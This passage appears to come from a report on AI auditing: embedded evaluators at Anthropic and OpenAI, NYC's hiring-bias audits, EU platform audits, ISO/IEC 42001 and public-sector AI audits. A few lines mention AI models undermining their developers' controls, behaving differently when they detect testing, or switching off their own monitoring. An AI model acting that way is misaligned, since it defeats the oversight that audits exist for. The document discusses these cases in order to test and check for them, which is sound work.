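At AAL-1, an auditor of the chatbot company might accept its database as a complete list of complaints. At AAL-2, she might compare the database with the server's logs and interview the people who sort the messages. To rule out deception altogether, she would have to establish that the company has no second inbox. That is much harder, because a company that hides a second inbox well would show her the same records as an honest one.

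### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for three of the teams are public in some detail:

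| Team | People and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material in agreed sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
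| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their written reasoning, and selected safety tests | Non-public information, and any result about models that only staff can use |

METR will begin its work at OpenAI by looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks much like contract work. It could well make the models safer, but it is technical help for the developer rather than an independent audit.

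None of the companies can simply suppress a conclusion they dislike. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce are allowed to tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work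 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The restriction on conversations matters because employees can tell an auditor which records to ask for. If an engineer has to go through the company first, she may decide not to mention that a monitor was off for a week. Requiring confirmation before publication is more reasonable, since a casual remark may be wrong. A better rule would let auditors talk to anyone and then look for evidence of what they were told.

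METR's first results from Anthropic show how much of an audit's evidence can be redacted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

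By this measure, METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since it used internal data and interviews to answer a question about the whole company. Transluce's six weeks of work seem closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI selects the tests Transluce will see.

### Periodic and continuous auditing

A periodic audit happens at set times, while a continuous audit keeps collecting evidence between reports. Most outside tests of frontier models have been short and tied to a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days for a biosecurity test of GPT-5.5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader, month-long exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

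Assessing four companies in the same month made them easier to compare, but an assessment in spring can't cover what changed in summer. Suppose a company's monitoring of its agents stops working for 60 days. If an auditor tests it on one random day in the year, the chance of picking one of those days is 60 ÷ 365, or about 16%. An embedded assessor who checks weekly would notice within a week. A periodic auditor can gain some of this advantage by also examining the whole year's logs, if the company kept them.

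Continuous work also has drawbacks. Employing six assessors all year costs twelve times as much as employing them for one month, and assessors who share an office with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Embedded assessments can be periodic too. The Apollo and Transluce pilots are long but have end dates, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller one in early 2027.

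Brundage and colleagues would combine the two. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that may change daily. Like the claim about the triage model, each finding would lapse when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true. At the chatbot company, a simple program could count late reviews every week, while a person would return once a year to read the complaints that staff had classified as ordinary.

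### Illinois's annual audits

The embedded assessments are voluntary, but Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, with annual audits required from 2028. California and New York require incident reports, but a company can only report the incidents it notices. An auditor can look for incidents the company missed.

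A developer should prepare well before the first audit. An auditor who arrives in 2028 will want to see how the company made its safety decisions over the preceding months, and nobody can produce reliable records of those decisions afterwards. The company could have an internal team rehearse the audit in 2027, using the document and interview requests the company expects from an outside auditor.

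A yearly schedule also leaves long gaps. A developer could train a model, use it internally for months and replace it before the next auditor arrived. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every significant model from the past year, including those no longer in use. Frequency matters less than depth, because the public would probably learn more from a yearly audit at AAL-2 than from a quarterly one in which the auditor only read what the company provided.

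### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it examines may be reluctant to risk losing it as a client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One option is for developers to pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

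METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. But money is only one source of influence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. After the essay appeared in September, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic could revoke METR's access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

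A legal duty such as Illinois's would help, because a company could then change its auditor but not go without one. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, for example by funding them and keeping them independent.

### What confidentiality allows

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A detailed account of how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it, and details of training could help competitors. But secrecy makes the auditor's judgement hard to check. After METR's November report, a committee of the UK parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, told the committee's chair that it refused to provide the unredacted report, and accepted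 that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That is a serious loss because outsiders who see only a general verdict can't distinguish a competent, tough evaluator from a friendly one (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

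Different audiences can receive different versions of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public summary and a full report for the board and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review. A parliament that can't have a copy of the full report could ask for two or three of its own experts to read it at the company's office, under a duty of secrecy. The experts could then tell parliament whether the evidence left out of the public version supports the published conclusions.

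### The shortage of auditors

Few organisations can carry out these audits. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, and groups of auditors that pool their skills when none has enough alone. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of US listed companies. Expanding the field quickly is risky, because an auditor with a certificate but little experience may only tick boxes.

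Much audit work doesn't need rare skills. A competent accountant could test the 48-hour promise. Machine learning specialists could then spend their time on questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### When criteria go out of date

A standard can take years to write, and an AI company may change its models several times before the standard is finished. For some risks, nobody has agreed on a good test. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should focus on producing evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead bases its design on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

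The two approaches suit different questions. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. That claim is specific enough for one clear counterexample to disprove it, even if no search could fully confirm it. A claim that "the risk is low" gives an auditor much less to test, and an open investigation of the kind Cotra describes would probably teach more. The report from such an investigation should present a scientific judgement with its uncertainties, and nobody should advertise it as a passed audit.

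When a requirement can stay stable, it helps to separate it from the test. For example, "An agent must not be able to switch off its own monitoring" could stay in a standard for a decade, while the methods for trying to make an agent do it might need replacing every few months. The auditor should choose and record the current methods, and keep some test cases secret so that the company can't train its next model to pass them.

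## Judging whether required audits work

The first audits required in Illinois are not due until 2028, but audits under two older laws can already be studied. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first yearly audits in late 2024. In New York, few employers in the main study had published an audit, and the city has done little checking. In the EU, nearly all of these platforms publish audits, nearly all of which are negative, but it is hard to tell how much changes afterwards.

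### New York City's bias audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or a promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. These duties fall on the employer, although it usually rents the tool from a vendor and can't inspect the model or its training data.

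The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US discrimination law has a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can publish it and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

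### What the impact ratio misses

The ratio doesn't show how many people a difference affects. It is 0.67 if a tool selects 2% of women and 3% of men, and also if it selects 60% of women and 90% of men. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the tool selects 10 fewer women than men in the first case and 300 fewer in the second.

The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. The warehouse tool that shortlisted exactly the applicants with a forklift licence would have a ratio of 0.6 for women, while a tool that picked names at random would have a ratio close to 1. Small differences can also compound. If an employer uses three tools in a row and each has a ratio of 0.85 for women, all three are above 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or about 0.61.

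The required audit leaves out age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the limited range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from broader audit requirements, but the law does omit these groups. Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let them leave out some past data, such as data from certain periods, if the public summary discloses the omission. The rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the tool or interpret the evidence.

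Small groups make the ratio unstable. Suppose a tool selects 30% of a large group, and only 20 people from a smaller group apply. If it selects four of them, the ratio is 0.67. If it selects five, the ratio is 0.83, so one person decides whether the result is above the rule of thumb. The table shows how often chance alone would give a misleading result:

| Applicants in the smaller group | Chance that a tool with equal selection rates falls below 0.8 | Chance that a tool with a true ratio of 0.67 reaches 0.8 |
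|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 37% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 2,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

The city's rules let auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it is a poor cut-off because it depends on the group's share of the data rather than its size. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. A better rule would set a minimum number of applicants and require a plausible range beside each ratio.

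### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff, and the search covered only the first months of enforcement.

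The study found no visible audit for 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show that they all broke the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it keeps private or that is hard to find on its website. It may also send its notices by email, which the law allows. Only some of these cases would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which case applies. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

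Most of the uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool. The law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose the retail chain opened a shop in New York. The law would cover its hiring tool if managers called the top five names without reading further, but not if they gave the ranking no more weight than the interview or the applicant's experience. The chain would decide for itself whether the law applied, and no applicant could check that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

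The published results also probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. For example, if 40 of 100 audited employers had a ratio below 0.8, and one of those 40 published its audit while 30 of the other 60 did, the public would see one bad result in 31.

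Employers have a reason to keep a bad audit private, and publishing is riskiest for those whose tools most need attention. The city's penalties run up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises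 Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

The 17 are possible violations, and they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, if all of them were real, the department had caught no more than about 6% of the problems. The 32 companies also came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The department had therefore looked only at employers that had published something, so the comparison can't be used to judge those that hadn't.

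The state's auditors also tested the city's complaint line by calling it. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had received only two complaints, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Even if three-quarters of all complaints were misrouted, people would have made only about eight. The total is probably so low because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool ranked them, let alone whether anyone audited it.

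The department's head had already told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt 2026) reports that the department did not consistently use that office's help when deciding whether a tool was covered.

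In its reply to the audit, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. These refusals weaken its claim about the lack of evidence, because the department can't know whether violations are widespread if it mostly waits for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law doesn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state found it does.

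The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists automated decisions among Levine's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in a speech around the start of October, he stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's strategy for regulating AI. A bill introduced in May would give the department its own AI oversight office. Law firms have an interest in warning clients about tougher enforcement, so their forecasts are weak evidence that it will happen. Better evidence would be a new review of the same 32 companies that finds what the state found, followed by a review of employers that have published nothing.

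### Yearly audits of the largest platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act covers far more than AI, but much of it concerns software that recommends posts, selects advertisements or removes content. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission decides which services qualify (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

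These companies must assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the standard for this check as "a reasonable level of assurance", which in accounting means high but not absolute confidence.

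The overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Act, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to recommend specific corrections and a timetable if the opinion is not positive. The company then has a month to report what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation.

In the first round of audits, in 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative opinion, and Wikipedia was the exception. For the second round, Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, one positive (the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published theirs by early December 2025. The third round is under way, and some reports are still missing.

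These figures show that auditors are willing to criticise the companies that pay them. But they don't help readers compare platforms, because the negative label covers very different results. Compact's *From regulation to reality* notes that it includes both qualified opinions, where an auditor is satisfied apart from certain points, and adverse ones, where the failures are more serious. The auditor's conclusions on each duty are more useful for comparison than the overall opinion.

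### What the audits found about recommender systems and AI

Two duties concern recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees next. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. The first audits of these duties can't show which platform does better. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that platforms and auditors took different approaches, and that the results were too inconsistent to judge how well platforms reduce risk.

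Two auditors could both report that a platform complies with Article 38 after doing different checks. One might only confirm that the settings menu offers a feed without profiling. The other might test whether that option works, by switching several accounts with very different viewing histories to it and seeing whether their recommendations still reflect those histories. The second auditor would also need a few accounts with identical histories, to measure how much feeds differ by chance.

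Something similar happened with platforms' simpler duty to let influencers label their advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and found that all had passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

Auditors and the Commission have also concentrated on different problems. KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that content moderation drew the most negative conclusions in the second round, especially on handling users' complaints and reports from approved organisations. Most of the Commission's 58 requests for information concerned the assessment of risks to society, with recommender systems next. Auditors may find fault where the evidence is easiest to check, such as whether a complaint form works. But a request for information is only a question, so the difference doesn't prove that auditors missed anything.

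The auditors examine the companies' own risk assessments, which now discuss generative AI throughout. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google had added the risks of people discussing suicide with AI or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly made of people without their consent, but its assessment treats such images mainly as something users make elsewhere. An auditor who only checked that X had assessed the risk of AI images could miss the most important part of that risk, which is that Grok itself might make them.

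TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear how many AI-generated videos the platform had in total. An auditor could estimate this by checking a random sample of unlabelled videos, much as the chatbot company's auditor read complaints that staff had filed as ordinary.

### How good the audits are, and how the Commission uses them

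Researchers have mostly been disappointed by the first DSA audits. In the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), someone who had read most of the first reports called them repetitive and, in many ways, not very ambitious. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures about themselves. This is a serious weakness because outsiders had already questioned whether those disclosures were complete.

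The choice of auditors may be part of the problem. The accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out most of the first audits, and Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many already had business relationships with the platforms. They know how to test whether a company follows a procedure, but they may not be able to test a recommender system.

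X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, wrote a fairly critical report. It gave negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was investigating, something the large accounting firms were trying to avoid. X then chose a different auditor for the second round, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Other auditors could easily conclude that X wanted a milder report, though the change doesn't prove it.

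An auditor that criticizes a company can't force it to change, either. In 2026 FTI found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission can settle the dispute.

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators used the first year's assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. They can also use an audit to decide what to investigate. But a negative audit opinion does not lead to a fine by itself. The Commission has to investigate and reach its own decision, and can then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal,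 unsafe and counterfeit products.

Clearer criteria seem to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Similar guidelines on testing recommender systems would give auditors more specific criteria, though they would need updating as the systems changed.

### A short test for any audit duty

These two laws suggest five questions to ask about any law that requires audits:

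| Question | What to look for | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | An authority, or a rule that outsiders can check | The employer | The Commission, mainly from the number of users |
| Who picks the auditor? | A third party, or a company that must explain any change | The employer | The platform |
| What does the public see? | Full results in one place and a common format | A summary somewhere on the employer's website | Long reports, with confidential parts removed |
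| Who checks the audits? | An authority that re-examines some of them | A city department that mostly waits for complaints | The Commission and national regulators |
| What follows a bad finding? | A deadline for correction and a penalty for missing it | Nothing under this law | Recommendations and a written reply; a fine only after a separate investigation |

The first answer matters most, because the other four never apply to a company that can quietly exempt itself. The list of 23 platforms that owed an audit in 2025 was public, so people could see that Temu's and XNXX's were missing. Nobody has such a list of the New York employers that owe one. *Null Compliance* proposes covering every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and putting all audits in one public collection. This would include some tools that barely affect decisions, but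 it would let outsiders count the missing audits.

A penalty for bad audit results can encourage companies to hide them. A law can reduce this risk by punishing a missing audit more heavily than bad results that the company is correcting. For hiring tools, Connecticut will instead require employers to notify applicants from October 2027, without requiring a bias audit. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers still have some reason to test.

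A law could do well on all five questions and still require the wrong measurement. Perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more impact ratios, but those ratios would not show whether employers were hiring the right people. No one has shown that the law reduced discrimination, either. Researchers could test this by comparing the hiring rates of different groups before and after July 2023, using similar employers outside the city to account for other changes. The law may have had some effect even without good enforcement, because one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

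A reader can usually answer the first three questions from the text of a law, even one like Illinois's that hasn't produced an audit yet. For the other two, it helps to ask the regulator how many audits it re-examined last year and how many bad findings led to a correction that somebody checked. A regulator that can't provide either number probably doesn't know whether the audits work.

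## Using one audit across several sectors

A cross-sectoral audit applies common criteria to AI systems in different industries or public bodies. New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules, by contrast, each cover one kind of business. A company that rents out a language model may supply a hospital, a bank and a recruiter, each of which may answer to a different regulator. A cross-sectoral audit can save that company from answering the same question three times, and it lets readers compare organisations that no single regulator covers.

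A medical regulator wants to know how many ill patients a triage model misses, and a transport regulator wants to know how a robotaxi behaves near roadworks. A cross-sectoral auditor would ask both companies who is responsible for the system, how they measure its errors and what they did about the last bad result. Questions that apply to every sector have to be general, so these audits mostly examine how an organisation manages AI and rarely measure how well a system works.

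### Certifying the way an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for a certificate, whatever its size or industry. It needs:

- a defined scope, which may cover the whole organisation or only part of it
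- an AI policy from senior management, and people responsible for carrying it out
- a method for assessing and treating risks, and a separate assessment of how its AI could affect people and society
- a statement that goes through the standard's 38 reference controls and justifies each one the organisation includes or leaves out
- monitoring, internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals
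- a procedure for correcting failures and dealing with their causes

The standard sets no accuracy threshold. One of its controls covers monitoring AI systems in operation, but the retail chain could meet that control with a weekly count of overrides or a yearly accuracy check, as long as it could justify the choice.

Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, which last three years. They follow a schedule that also applies to other management standards:

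| Visit | When | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before certification | Reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready |
| Stage 2 | Before certification | Checks through interviews and records that people follow the procedures |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months | Examines part of the system, including internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier problems |
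| Recertification | Before the three years end | Reviews the whole system again |

If the auditor finds a major failure to meet the standard, the organisation must correct it before it gets the certificate. If the failure is minor, the organisation only needs an acceptable plan to correct it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, adding rules on AI expertise and audit time. Under the general standard, certifiers may not sell advice on the systems they certify. Some certifiers issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so a buyer who sees an older certificate should ask whether an accreditation body has since checked the certifier against the new standard.

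Certification, like any audit of a management system, covers the organisation's processes and does not measure how well its AI systems perform. One certified company could sell a triage model that catches 90% of ill patients, while another sells one that catches 60%. The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, which has a separate European standard, EN 18286, for its quality-management duty.

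### Auditing governments' own AI

Public audit offices can ask the same questions about AI in prisons, roads and care for the elderly. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI at four state agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, none of the four had periodically reviewed whether its AI was accurate and free of bias.

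*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reported that the corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but had no formal plan to measure its error rate. The vendor said that it reduced bias, but the auditors could not verify whether its methods worked. The error rate matters because most calls are presumably harmless. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless calls, staff would have 1,000 false leads, and some prisoners could be investigated as a result. The audit also found that the Office for the Aging had given lonely older people a voice-activated companion with no internal review process and no data protections in the contract.

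The motor vehicles department had stronger AI procedures than the other three, but it did not apply them to its facial recognition software. Its own definition of AI excluded the software, although the state's definition included it.

Auditing the four agencies together pointed to a shared cause at the state level for gaps that separate audits might have attributed to each agency. Government Technology reports that the state's AI policy was eight pages long, had two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal policies for details. The state had no inventory of its AI systems. DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including a stronger central policy, staff training and regular audits.

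The state has since published an inventory, but it is patchy. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any AI that could directly affect the public, 19 programs in total. The facial recognition software, in use since 2010, was still missing. The inventory leaves out purely internal tools, and agencies can ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety, so a gap doesn't prove that an agency failed to report. In June 2026 the state also dropped a rule that would have made some agencies assess risks with its technology office. Agencies now assess risks largely alone, so they are more likely to apply different definitions again.

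In August 2026, DiNapoli also followed up on a 2023 audit that had sampled New York City's police, schools, child services and buildings department. This follow-up was separate from his audit on Local Law 144. The city had only partially implemented each of his three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It still had to develop requirements for approving AI tools and monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its March report documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, more use of AI or both.

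The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, has looked more closely at individual systems. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes how the office published an audit framework in January 2021 and tested whether it was useful. The office then applied the framework to nine government algorithms. Some did simple jobs, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine, and others made partly automatic decisions about people. Six of the nine did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

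The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports six failures among the nine, but this does not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail, because the auditors selected the nine through a risk analysis. Even in a random sample of nine, six failures would be consistent with an overall failure rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The auditors also warned that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

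Examining a whole government this closely is hard. In October 2024 the same office reported that 70 Dutch government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. An audit office could ask all of them a few general questions and test only a small, risky group in detail.

Elsewhere, auditors have found similar gaps in management. In 2024 the UK's National Audit Office found that the government's draft AI strategy did not yet set out who had overall responsibility for delivering it (*Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*). The office has since published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). Virginia's state watchdog found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks, according to Mirshahi's *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (2026). Cohn's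 *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that the US tax agency has hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them.

These audits found similar gaps, so the gaps are probably common. But most of the findings are about missing policies, lists and reviews, so New York's corrections department could write every document the auditors wanted and still flag the wrong phone calls.

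### Banking's model risk guidance

Banks have a longer tradition of testing the models themselves. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to list their models, have people other than the developers challenge them, and compare predictions with what happened. Suppose a credit model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 3% do. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the bank noticed and followed its own procedure. A bank's validator would try to find out why 100 more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted, and whether the bank should keep using the model for lending decisions.

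Three federal regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Any contract or bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 needs updating.

The replacement still covers validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors, but it is weaker. One of the three regulators is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank used a language model to summarise loan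 applications and a statistical model to score them, the guidance would cover the scoring but not the summaries.

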